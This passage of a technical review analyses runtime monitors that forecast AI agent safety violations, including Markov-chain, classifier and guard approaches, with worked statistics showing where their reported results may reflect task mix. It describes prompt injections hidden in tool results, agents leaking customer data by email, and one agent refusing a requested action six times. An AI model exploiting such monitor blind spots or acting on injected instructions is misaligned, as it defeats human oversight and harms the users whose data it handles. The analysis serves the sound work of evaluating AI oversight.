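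M(*h*) = 0.13 + 0.74 · M(*h* − 1) + 0.13 · E(*h* − 1)

E(*h*) = 0.07 + 0.81 · E(*h* − 1) + 0.12 · C(*h* − 1)

C(*h*) = 0.07 + 0.93 · C(*h* − 1)

and all three are zero at *h* = 0. For two steps from the mild level, the sum is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235. Repeating the calculation, with a similar equation for the safe level, fills in the table.

| Steps ahead | From safe | From mild | From elevated | From critical |
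|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 32.2% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 39.3% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 45.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The published five-step figures are 46.3% from mild and 29.5% from critical. The small differences come from rounding in the matrix.

When the agent proposes an action, the monitor computes the new state, looks up the probability and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold. The lookup takes less than a microsecond. The monitor uses a separate matrix for each of four task categories (data handling, communication, system administration and code debugging), so someone has to specify the task's category.

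### Why "mild" looks riskier than "critical"

In the pooled matrix, an agent at the mild level is more likely to reach a violation within five steps than an agent at the critical level. The immediate reason is that 13% of steps from mild lead straight to a violation, compared with 7% from critical. An agent at the safe level is only about four percentage points less likely than one at the critical level to reach a violation within five steps.

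Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to the mix of tasks. Mild states are common in communication runs, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states occur in every category. Under their rules, an agent that reads a password while repairing a server and then runs any command stays at the critical level until the run ends, even if it never sends anything out.

An example with invented numbers shows how pooling can reverse the order. Suppose that in risky tasks the chance of a violation on the next step is 15% from a mild state and 20% from a critical one, and that in quiet tasks it is 1% and 2%. The critical state is worse in both kinds of task. But if 80% of the mild states and only 30% of the critical states come from risky tasks, the pooled rates are 12.2% for mild and 7.4% for critical. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that within each category the higher levels have higher probabilities,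 as intended.

### Why the chain predicts that every agent will break the rules

SafetyDrift's abstract states that "every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised". This follows from the design of the chain. The violated state is the only one the agent can never leave, and the agent can reach it from every other state, so given unlimited steps it eventually will. An agent at the critical level, for example, has a 93% chance of avoiding a violation on each step, so its chance of avoiding one for *n* steps is 0.93ⁿ, which is 48% for ten steps, 2.7% for 50 and 0.07% for 100.

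Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the result to the rule that data exposure and tool power never fall. The chain would give the same result if these levels could fall, as long as a violation stayed possible and the run had no other way to end.

The chain has no state for a finished task, so a run that ends safely drops out of the counts. The average run in their data had 8.3 steps, the longest had 25, and 171 of the 357 finished without a violation. Suppose that on each step at the critical level, 7% of agents violate, 10% finish and 83% continue. The chance of ever reaching a violation would then be 7/17, or 41%, and the chance within five steps would be 25% instead of 30%. The missing state therefore affects short forecasts too, because a five-step forecast made two steps before the agent finishes includes three steps that will never happen.

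*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a chain with two endings, success and failure. The matrix *Q* holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states. The matrix (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each unfinished state before the run ends, and multiplying these visits by the exit probabilities gives the chance of each ending. In the example above, the agent spends an average of 1/(1 − 0.83) = 5.9 steps at the critical level, which gives the same 41% chance as before (5.9 × 0.07). If a time limit cuts a run short, the method counts the run's moves but records no ending. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents complete their tasks and stop, and base their monitor on short horizons.

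### The monitor and the type of task

The 357 runs came from Claude Sonnet, which attempted 40 simulated tasks five to ten times each. Dhodapkar and Pishori held out 72 runs for testing, 38 of which ended in a violation. Their monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the harmless runs. Because the test set was small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms.

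These figures are good, but a monitor could match them without using any data from the runs. The paper gives the number of violations in each category.

| Category | Runs | With a violation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

Suppose an operator flags only the communication and data-handling runs, and flags all of them before they start. This catches 180 of the 186 violations and flags 20 of the 171 harmless runs, for a detection rate of 96.8% and a false-alarm rate of 11.7%. Dhodapkar and Pishori do not make this comparison, but their table contains the numbers needed for it. If the operator ranked all the runs by the violation rate of their category, the AUROC would be 0.96.

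The match is probably even closer on the test set. Dhodapkar and Pishori drew it evenly from each category and outcome, so it should contain about 20 communication runs, all violations, and about 20 data-handling runs, of which 16 are violations and four are harmless. Flagging every run in those two categories would catch 36 of 38 violations and flag 4 of 34 harmless runs, which exactly matches the monitor's published rates. This is an inference, because the paper does not list the test runs by category.

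For data handling, the forecast five-step probability of a violation was between 56% and 67% from every level, including "safe". For system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every level. Any alert threshold between 5% and 56% would therefore raise an alert in every data-handling run and in no system administration or debugging run, whatever the agent did.

Data handling is the only category with a real mix of outcomes, so it is the only one that could test whether the monitor distinguishes between runs within a category. The paper doesn't report separate detection and false-alarm rates for it, so the monitor's overall score could reflect only differences between tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues demonstrated this problem in predictors of task failure.

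Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps based on the tools and files involved, and a language model labelled the rest. The rules do not depend on what a message contains or on the order of the steps. An agent could email a harmless question, then read customer records, then permanently delete a temporary file. The second rule would record a violation because the agent had used the network, touched sensitive data and done something irreversible, even though no data had left the company.

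This also makes the comparison with other monitors hard to interpret. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of harmless runs. When it was shown the last three actions, it detected 57.9% and raised false alarms on 47.1%. But these judges had no statistics on task categories, and a judge that correctly found nothing private in an email would have counted as missing a violation. A simple monitor that flagged risky tools detected 44.7%. Every violation under the rules involves a network tool, so this monitor should have raised an alert by the violating step. Its score is apparently low because the comparison credited only earlier alerts, although blocking the email at that step would still have prevented the violation.

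Dhodapkar and Pishori also ran 19 tasks with a smaller model, Claude Haiku. Its rate of moving from mild to violated was 11.6%, close to Sonnet's 11.9% on the same tasks. They suggest that the pattern depends more on the structure of the task and the available tools than on the model. If so, one chain could be used for several models, but for the same reason it may be of little use for predicting a particular run.

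### The Markov assumption

A Markov chain's forecast depends only on the current state. If the state leaves out something that affects later actions, the forecast can be wrong even when every transition probability is correct on average.

Suppose half the agents at a certain level have removed the names from their summary and will never leak them, while the other half have a 26% chance of leaking them on each step. The average is 13%, so a chain predicts a leak within five steps with probability 1 − 0.87⁵, or 50%. The true probability is half of 1 − 0.74⁵, or 39%. Each step without a leak makes it more likely that the agent has removed the names, but the chain still uses 13% for the next step.

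Researchers can test the Markov assumption by checking whether states before the current one help to predict the next. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.6% when the model also used the previous state and to 83.6% with the two previous states. A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption, but Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler model because a monitor that remembered one extra state had the same detection and false-alarm rates. This would be expected if the alerts depended mainly on the task category.

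*AutoTool* (2025) found a larger effect of memory in 322 runs of an agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The runs contained 6,014 tool calls. The study measured uncertainty about the next tool in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options. Without any history, the uncertainty was 3.50 bits, or about 11 options. Knowing the last tool reduced it to 2.52 bits, or about six options, and knowing the last two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four. A model that uses only the last tool therefore misses a good deal of information about which tool comes next.

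A chain can include more history if each state also records the previous level. For example, a state could be "mild, previously safe" instead of "mild". With five levels, this makes 25 states instead of five, and developers have to estimate transitions for all of them from the same recorded runs. They must choose between states that omit important facts and states that they have hardly observed.

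In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) replace each message in a run with a short label for the kind of action, such as "search" or "edit", and treat all prefixes that end in the same action as one state. Their models of twelve collections of agent runs have only 7 to 43 states. Knowing the previous action reduced uncertainty about the next one by 51% to 68%.

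Features based on these Markov models predicted task failure, not rule-breaking, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. On a set of customer-service tasks, a single Markov model built from the runs of four language models could reproduce the action sequences of each. Cho and colleagues conclude that, in those tasks, the pattern of actions in a run depends more on the software around the agent than on the language model. Their states would be too coarse for the email rule, because "send email" is the same state whether or not the agent has just read confidential records.

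*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends two checks before relying on a chain. The first compares when successful runs finish with when the chain predicts they will. The second tests whether a model that uses one extra past state fits better, after a penalty for its added complexity. On 15 sets of synthetic runs that did depend on an extra state, the timing check found no problem in any set, while the memory check rejected the chain for all 15. A chain can therefore predict the timing of successes well and still be wrong about how runs develop. All the runs in these tests were synthetic, and the paper states that they do not prove that real agent runs satisfy the Markov assumption.

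### ProbGuard's learned chain

ProbGuard, called Pro2Guard in an earlier version, applies the same idea with states designed for each rule. Wang and colleagues ask an expert to choose a few true-or-false statements that matter for the rule. In the stove example, the statements are that the stove is on, that the agent is in the kitchen, and that the agent has been away too long. Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the expert rules out impossible states and impossible moves between states.

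Whether a rule with a deadline is violated depends on elapsed time, so ProbGuard includes a clock in the state for these rules. One traffic rule requires a car to move within ten seconds of a green light when the way is clear. The green light starts a countdown of 100 steps, each a tenth of a second long. Moving off cancels the countdown, and reaching zero counts as a violation. Because the countdown is part of the state, the chain does not need a separate record of when the light changed.

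Rare moves may not appear in the recorded runs. ProbGuard can handle this by adding one to the count of every possible move. If the agent visited a state ten times, never went on to a violation, and had three possible next states, the estimated chance of a violation is (0 + 1)/(10 + 3) = 7.7% instead of zero. With few observations, the added counts can greatly change the forecast.

ProbGuard then computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

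Wang and colleagues also calculate how many runs they would need for a guarantee. They ask for an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence. For the stricter form of the guarantee, the number of visits *n* to each state must satisfy

*n* ≥ (1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [ ¼ − (max |½ − *p*| − ⅔ε)² ].

Here ε is the permitted error, 0.1, and δ′ is the permitted chance of failure, 0.05, divided by the number of states. The values *p* are the estimated probabilities of the moves out of the state. B measures how much a small error in one of these probabilities can grow in the final forecast. For a chain with eight states, B = 1 and two equally likely moves, the formula requires about 340 visits to the state, or about 34,000 if B = 10.

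For the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In driving, a car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, which raised B above ten million. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped the added counts for driving and used a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored, which would have required 185 to 1,016 runs.

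The experiments used 30 runs for each driving scenario and each household task, and the paper presents them as a test of whether the method is useful with a small number of runs. But 30 runs are few for estimating rare events. If a violation happens in 3% of runs, there is a 40% chance that a sample of 30 contains none. Even a large sample would guarantee only that the chain's probabilities are close to the true averages for the chosen states. It would not correct for states that omit a relevant fact, or for a future that depends on how the agent reached its current state.

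### The driving tests

The driving tests used Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. Wang and colleagues ran Apollo through seven scenarios that led to a collision or a breach of traffic law, and ProbGuard raised an alert before every violation. They compared ProbGuard with the margin-based monitor in *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), which computes a robustness score for the car's planned path.

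REDriver also repairs the planned path. In one example, a car is approaching a light that will turn red. Six seconds ahead, the planned path scores 6.15, below a threshold of 10. Each metre further back adds 0.5 to the score, so REDriver moves the planned position back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 metres. REDriver bases its forecast on the car's plan for the current journey, whereas ProbGuard uses data from earlier runs.

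The table gives the warning times in seconds for a lenient and a strict version of ProbGuard and for two of REDriver's three tested thresholds.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, alert below 30% safe | ProbGuard, alert below 70% safe | REDriver, threshold 0.8 | REDriver, threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
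| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 21.06 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The strict setting gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but it also raised a false alarm on every safe run. The false-alarm rate was 75% with the threshold at 50%, and zero at 30%. An operator who could not accept many false alarms would have to use the 30% setting, where three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One of those came a hundredth of a second before, too late for any response.

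The third scenario, a left turn across traffic, shows why the strict setting raised the alarm so early. The chain estimated a 47% risk of collision for a slow car with a clear road and a 57% risk when another vehicle had priority. The corresponding chances of staying safe are 53% and 43%, so the strict monitor alerts in both situations and the lenient one in neither. Wang and colleagues describe these probabilities as well calibrated but do not compare them with observed collision rates.

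In the first, second and seventh scenarios, the warning time was the same at every ProbGuard threshold. The estimated chance of staying safe must have either started below 30% or dropped past all the thresholds at once. If it started below 30%, the chain may have learned only that the scenario usually ends in a violation. The violating runs came from scenarios chosen to produce violations, and the safe runs came from six scenarios such as lane changes and pedestrian crossings. The test is therefore little evidence that ProbGuard can separate a safe run from a violating run of the same scenario.

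REDriver's weakness in this comparison comes partly from mixed units. At a threshold of 0.8, it gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios. At 1.2 it warned in all seven, but Sun, Poskitt and colleagues had already found that thresholds of 1.0 and above cause trouble because many legal paths score exactly 1.

In the REDriver paper's tests at one junction, Apollo obeyed the traffic-light law in 18 of 100 runs without REDriver, often because it hesitated at a green light. With REDriver, it obeyed the law in 96 runs at a threshold of 0.9, but only 35 at 1.0 and 24 at 1.2. Between 0.9 and 1.0, the share of planned paths that REDriver altered jumped from 3.6% to 42.6%, as it started to correct driving that needed no correction.

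The fairest available comparison is between ProbGuard at 30% and REDriver at 0.8. ProbGuard warned earlier in five scenarios, though in one by only a hundredth of a second. REDriver warned earlier in one scenario, and the two tied in the remaining one. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so this comparison does not show which monitor warns earlier for the same number of false alarms.

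### The household tests

The second set of experiments did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now dated. The model controlled a simulated household robot, and ProbGuard either stopped the run or sent the agent a warning. The warning included the rule at risk, the current state and the predicted danger, and the agent could then change its plan.

Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task, so practically every run did one or the other. We can therefore calculate how many runs ProbGuard stopped and what would have remained if it had stopped the same number at random. The last two columns show the results of this calculation, which is not in the paper.

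| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe, random stopping | Completed, random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Stop below 30% safe | 29.17% | 48.96% | 31.7% | 46.4% |
| Stop below 50% safe | 21.35% | 41.14% | 25.4% | 37.1% |
| Stop below 70% safe | 5.20% | 20.31% | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| Stop below 90% safe | 2.60% | 10.42% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Warn below 90% safe | 14.07% | 47.74% | – | – |

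The strictest setting reduced unsafe runs by 94%, but it stopped 87% of all runs. Stopping the same share at random would have left twice as many unsafe runs and about a quarter fewer completed ones, so ProbGuard's forecasts were only somewhat better than chance. The strictest setting caught about 94% of unsafe runs and wrongly stopped about 82% of safe ones. At the most lenient setting, these rates were 28% and 18%. Joining the four settings into a curve gives an AUROC of roughly 0.63. Part of the margin over chance may reflect differences between tasks, because each task had its own Markov chain.

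Warning the agent worked better than stopping it. Unsafe runs fell by about two thirds, while the completion rate fell by one fifth. The forecast's contribution is less clear. At the same threshold, ProbGuard had stopped 87% of runs, so most agents in the warning condition probably received at least one reminder of the rule. Wang and colleagues, like Alamdari and colleagues, did not test the same reminder without a forecast.

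## Classifiers that read the trajectory so far

A classifier can read the whole trajectory so far, including the text of messages and tool results, and learn from recorded runs which details matter, whereas a Markov chain uses only the states its designers chose. But most records carry one label for the whole run, such as "failed" or "unsafe", and a live monitor needs a score after every step. Developers therefore have to decide what score each earlier step should have received.

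### Turning one label into a target for every step

The monitor in *PrefixGuard* predicts task failure. For a run of *T* steps and a horizon of *H* steps, the training target for the prefix that ends at step *t* is

1 if the run failed and *T* − *t* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise.

With *H* = 3, the last four prefixes of a failed run have the target 1. Its earlier prefixes and all prefixes of successful runs have the target 0. If a run as short as the email example counted as a failure, all its prefixes would have the target 1.

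A score trained this way estimates the probability that the run will both fail and end within three steps. If an agent makes a fatal mistake at step 2 but continues until step 40, the score should stay low for most of the run. With an unlimited horizon, every prefix of a failed run has the target 1, and the score estimates the probability that the run will fail at all. This allows much earlier warnings, but at the first step the monitor has little input besides the task, so it may just learn which tasks are hard.

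Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, use a compromise for a monitor that predicts unsafe behaviour. Every prefix of an unsafe run has the target 1, but mistakes on early prefixes count for less. The weight of the prefix at step *t* is

*w*ₜ = [ max(0, (*t*/*T* − ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ]^γ,

where ρ is the share of the run that carries no weight and γ controls how steeply the weight then rises. The table compares the three methods for a ten-step run that ended badly, with ρ = 0.4 and γ = 1 as illustrative values.

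| Step | Target, horizon of 3 | Target, unlimited horizon | Weight in TRACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues compared several training methods on ATBench, a set of synthetic agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and a test set of 99 unsafe and 101 safe runs.

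| Training method | Unsafe runs flagged before the last step | Safe runs flagged before the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Rising weights | 41 | 13 |
| No targets for earlier prefixes | 33 | 13 |
| Equal weights | 86 | 66 |
| Each step scored separately | 23 | 1 |

Training with equal weights more than doubled early detection, but the monitor then flagged two thirds of the safe runs. Training with rising weights caught eight more unsafe runs than training without targets for earlier prefixes, without raising more false alarms. The version with no memory of earlier steps caught the fewest unsafe runs, but its alerts were almost always right. Each version had its own alert threshold, so these results reflect different trade-offs and don't establish which method is best.

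### How PrefixGuard works

PrefixGuard first converts each step into a structured record. A language model reads twelve sample steps from a benchmark and writes rules for splitting a raw step into seven fields, including the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. Ordinary code then applies these rules, so the monitor never calls a language model while an agent is running. In the May 2026 version of the paper, structured records gave better predictions than raw text on all four benchmarks.

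A small neural network then sorts each record into one of 16 or 32 event types. It learns whichever grouping helps to predict failure, without anyone defining the types in advance. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each event, turns the sequence into a risk score.

The benchmarks cover web browsing (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), coding (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench). In the September 2026 version, the monitor detected between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, though detection rates at some individual horizons fell outside this range. Any alert before the last step counts as a detection, so some alerts may have left the operator almost no time to act.

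Language models did poorly when the researchers asked them to judge the same prefixes without any training examples. The May version measures ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is the average precision as the alert threshold falls until the monitor catches every prefix with the target 1. Guessing would score the share of prefixes that have the target 1. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.450 on a sample where guessing would have scored 0.43, while the trained monitor scored 0.900 on the full test set. On customer service, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better relative to guessing, scoring 0.396 against 0.095. The trained monitor had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of runs how long runs usually last, which helps when the target depends on the number of steps left.

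Every task in the evaluation also appears in the training data. In the May version, the SkillsBench and TerminalBench collections contain more than 45,000 runs but only 89 tasks each, and the structured records can include task identifiers. The monitor could therefore have learned how often each task fails, which would not help it with a new task.

### What the horizon changes

With a longer horizon, more prefixes count as positive, so the AUPRC rises even if the alarms are no more useful. On SkillsBench, the AUPRC rose from 0.591 with a five-step horizon to 0.967 with an unlimited one, while the detection rate barely changed, from 68.8% to 69.6%. At intermediate horizons, the detection rate was lower, at 55% to 59%.

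The September version gives fuller results for a simplified monitor that replaces the recurrent network with a finite-state model. On the two benchmarks below, the simplified monitor detected failures about as often as the recurrent network, but its lead time (the share of the run remaining after the first alert) was slightly shorter.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs detected | Average lead time | False-alarm rate |
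|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.6% | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| τ²-Bench | 8 steps | 99.6% | 21.0% | 8.4% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 83.6% | 43.6% | 7.0% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96.3% | 13.0% | 6.4% |
| TerminalBench | 8 steps | 93.8% | 26.3% | 8.3% |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 56.6% | 36.3% | 5.0% |

Extending the horizon from three steps to eight gave considerably more warning time and reduced detection only slightly. An unlimited horizon gave even more warning time, but the monitor missed many more failures. Detection in the last row also varied widely between copies of the monitor trained from different random starting points.

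### A model that people can inspect

The finite-state model's main purpose is to show people what a risk score is based on. Each state groups similar histories and has its own estimated risk. In the May version, a reviewer looked at examples from each WebArena state and named what the agent was doing. *PrefixGuard* reports a risk of 52% for a state in which the agent clicks repeatedly without typing, and 10% for one in which it enters login details.

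Simplifying a monitor can also make it useless as an alarm. In the September version, the finite-state model never raised an alert on WebArena at any horizon. The researchers set the alert threshold by conformal calibration on 136 successful runs, with a 10% budget that allowed at most 12 of them to trigger an alert. At least 15 passed through the highest-risk state, so allowing alerts in that state would have exceeded the budget. The threshold therefore ended up above every score the model could give. The recurrent network avoids this problem because it gives almost every run a different score.

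Chance can affect when a monitor raises an alert, even when an agent's behaviour is plainly going wrong. In one command-line run, the agent repeated the same refusal six times, although each reply asked it for exactly one executable action. Two copies of the finite-state monitor alerted at the first step. A third, which differed only in its random starting point, did not alert until the run ended.

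*PrefixGuard* also tests whether breaking a rule predicts task failure. One rule for customer-service runs was that the agent should not make two changes without a lookup in between. Agents broke it in 35.3% of failed runs and 6.3% of successful ones. Among histories that the finite-state model assigned to one particular state, the estimated chance of failure within three steps was 9.8% if the agent had kept the rule and had no change still awaiting a lookup, 15.8% if it had made a change and not yet done a lookup, and 30.8% if it had already broken the rule. Adding this information raised the AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510.

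So a breach can be a precursor of failure, whereas a compliance officer needs precursors of the breach itself. The rule was also only approximate, because the learned event type for "change" included both restarting a phone and checking whether it could send messages. Checking changes nothing, so some recorded breaches were not real.

### High ranking scores with late alarms

The May version shows that a monitor can rank prefixes well and still give almost no early warning. The researchers set the recurrent monitor's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 10%, then counted how many failed runs it flagged at any step and how many it flagged before the final four prefixes.

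| Benchmark | AUPRC | AUPRC from guessing | Flagged at any step | Flagged before the final four prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.900 | 0.363 | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.696 | 0.089 | 97.9% | 19.2% |
| SkillsBench | 0.533 | 0.092 | 95.4% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench | 0.557 | 0.070 | 96.5% | 17.8% |

WebArena has the highest AUPRC and the worst early detection, partly because about 92% of its runs fail. Suppose a monitor could detect when a run was within three steps of its end but could not distinguish a failing run from a successful one. It would give high scores to the last four prefixes of every run. About 92% of those prefixes would belong to failures, so its AUPRC would be roughly 0.92, slightly better than PrefixGuard's.

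The training target also discourages early alerts. Before the final four prefixes, a failing run has the target 0, just like a successful run, so a monitor that matched its targets perfectly would never alert that early. The 0.7% figure therefore reflects the chosen horizon as well as a lack of evidence in the prefix. But the target does not account for the 71.3% of WebArena failures that the monitor missed altogether.

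On SkillsBench, the monitor flagged nearly every failed run, but the average alert came with only 1.7% of the run left, or about half a step in a run of average length. The last record of a run may contain evidence of the outcome, and an alert based on it is closer to reading the result than to predicting it. The September version excludes alerts at the last step from its detection rate, and at horizons of five steps or more the rate on SkillsBench is 55% to 70%. Other parts of the method also changed, so the new counting rule may not explain the whole drop.

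The finite-state model in the September version shows the same dependence on the last step. With a horizon of three, its AUPRC on customer service was 0.638 for all prefixes but 0.457 without the final prefix of each run. On TerminalBench, it fell from 0.398 to 0.179. Some of this drop is automatic, because leaving out the final prefixes removes about a quarter of the positive prefixes.

### The observability ceiling

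No monitor can warn of a failure that has left no trace in the prefix. The May version tries to quantify this limit. Let *r* be the share of all prefixes with target 1, and let π be the share of those positive prefixes that contain visible evidence of failure. The remaining positive prefixes look exactly like negative ones.

The best possible monitor gives its highest scores to the positive prefixes with visible evidence. Up to that point its precision is 100%. It can only guess among the rest, so its precision falls gradually to *r*. The area under this curve is the observability ceiling:

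A(π, *r*) = π + *r*(1 − π)²/(1 − π*r*) + [*r*π(1 − π)(1 − *r*)/(1 − π*r*)²] · ln(1/(π*r*)).

If half of the positive prefixes contain visible evidence, the highest possible AUPRC is 0.60 when 10% of all prefixes are positive and 0.76 when 36% are. The same amount of evidence allows a much higher AUPRC on a benchmark with short runs and frequent failures, so comparing AUPRC across benchmarks can be misleading.

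The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from an AUPRC the minimum share of positive prefixes that must have been distinguishable from negative ones. For WebArena, where the AUPRC was 0.900, that minimum was 77.6%. It was 62.1% for τ²-Bench, 47.8% for TerminalBench and 43.0% for SkillsBench. These figures may include prefixes that were distinguishable only because they showed signs that the run was about to end. The ceiling cannot separate those signs from signs of trouble, and it does not show how early the evidence appears.

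The September version drops the ceiling and adds a more direct check, in which AI agents reviewed 500 failed runs for specific problems, such as repeated repairs that did not work. They found a visible problem in 353 runs and found none in the other 147, of which 87 came from SkillsBench. The reviewers read each run to its end, so a live monitor would have had less information.

Visible trouble is also an unreliable warning. The reviewers found 23 cases in which an agent repeatedly misused a tool, and the agent later corrected the problem in 16 of them. All 23 cases came from failed runs, but the 16 agents that corrected the problem must have failed for some other reason.

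### Reading risk from an observer model

TRACES uses a second language model as an observer that reads the transcript. The monitor takes the observer's hidden states at each of the agent's actions. Unlike a probe of the acting model, this method doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so it can monitor an agent that an outside company provides.

Li and colleagues first trained a small network to describe these hidden states in terms of eight recurring patterns. A recurrent network then read the patterns, the hidden states and the change since the previous step, and estimated the probability that the whole run would be labeled "unsafe". The observers were small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

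Across ATBench and three versions of ASSEBench, another collection of agent runs, TRACES flagged between 32.2% and 62.1% of unsafe runs before their last step. To measure how well monitors ranked unsafe runs above safe ones, Li and colleagues averaged the AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run. On ATBench, TRACES averaged 0.82 with the better observer, and the best competing monitor averaged 0.63.

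TRACES is designed to forecast, since it is trained to predict the label of the whole run, but its tests do not show that it forecasts violations. An alert counts as early if it comes before the last step, even if the agent has already done the unsafe thing. For example, if an agent sent a confidential email at step 4 of a ten-step run, an alert at step 7 would still count as early.

Li and colleagues describe one run in which the alert does seem to have come in time. The agent gathered business data, stored personal details in a customer database, used account credentials and finally created a checkout session without asking for confirmation. The risk score rose sharply at step 6, before the checkout. The score also jumped in a different run when the agent retrieved a payee's details, but the agent then verified them properly and the run was safe. The monitor may be detecting sensitive kinds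 of work, in which violations are common but not inevitable.

The results for ASSE-Security, one of the ASSEBench sets, support the same conclusion. The average AUROC was 0.969, and since no AUROC can exceed 1, the value after the first fifth of the run must have been at least 0.876. These runs average fewer than six turns, so the monitor could separate most safe and unsafe runs after one or two actions, when its input was little more than the request. Such early separation could help in deciding which requests to refuse, but it is weak evidence that the monitor tracks rising risk within a run.

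Some of the learned patterns may also be specific to the benchmark. In the pattern most closely linked to unsafe runs in ATBench, a tool returned an irrelevant web page and the agent carried on anyway. Of the steps that activated this pattern most strongly, 96.7% came from unsafe runs. Relying on an irrelevant page is careless, but many company policies would not prohibit it.

When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3-4B version on ATBench and tested it on ASSE-Security, its average AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.697. Early detection rose from 56.3% to 78.8%, which they count as successful transfer. But accuracy on complete runs fell from 95.0% to 77.1%, so the monitor was probably just raising more alarms, both correct and false.

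### Stopping before the next model call

In *PROACT-Agent*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled each prefix of a recorded run separately, which avoids the problem of spreading one label over the whole run. They asked several language models whether the agent could safely continue from each prefix, and used another model to settle disagreements. They then discarded everything after the first unsafe prefix, because a working guard would have stopped the run there. The resulting dataset has 155,780 labelled prefixes in English and Chinese.

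The guard trained on this data checks the context after each tool result and before the next call to the agent's model. It labels whether the current context is unsafe to continue, so it detects problems that are already visible and does not estimate what will happen later. In the email run, the guard would have to flag the saved summary, before any personal data had left the company. If it didn't, its next check would come after the email had been sent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the guard cannot undo a tool call that has already produced a result.

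A classifier can still recognize danger before harm occurs if the danger comes from outside the agent. In the AgentDojo attacks, an instruction is hidden in an email, web page or other tool result, and the guard can check that content before the agent follows the instruction. Over 10,439 test cases, the guard reduced the share of successful attacks from 20.8% to 0.4%. It also stopped 7 of 97 runs that contained no attack.

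These figures don't show how often the guard stopped runs in which the attack would have failed anyway. Without the guard, the agent resisted or failed to carry out about four fifths of the attacks. The guard ends a run as soon as it finds an unsafe context, which it did in 7,432 of 7,501 cases in a related analysis. Many of those runs would probably have ended without a successful attack, and some would have completed the user's task. Deleting the hidden instruction and letting the agent continue might have prevented as much harm with less disruption.

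Jia and colleagues also tested the guard on runs from two collections kept out of training. It identified the first unsafe prefix, without blocking any earlier one, in 90.6% of unsafe runs. Two existing guards did so in 58.0% and 60.4%, but neither had been trained on this kind of label.

Finding the first unsafe prefix may have been easier than it sounds, because most of the unsafe runs were probably unsafe from the first prefix. The guard wrongly blocked 4.0% of the safe prefixes that came before an unsafe one, yet these early blocks lowered its score by only 1.2 percentage points. If every unsafe run had contained at least one earlier safe prefix, the drop would probably have been about 4 points or more. The other two guards show a similar gap. Runs that were unsafe from the start probably often began with a harmful user request, and in those cases the guard only had to recognise that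 the request was harmful.

Language models produced the labels for both training and testing, so a high score shows that the guard agrees with those models. Jia and colleagues have not systematically checked with human annotators whether the boundaries are in the right place. People might well disagree about where the boundary is in a gradual leak like the email run.

### Plans in the agent's written reasoning

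Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it as part of the prefix. Suppose the email agent wrote, before saving the summary, that it would include customers' names and addresses so the consultant could contact them. That sentence would be a precursor two steps before the violation and much more specific than a risk score.

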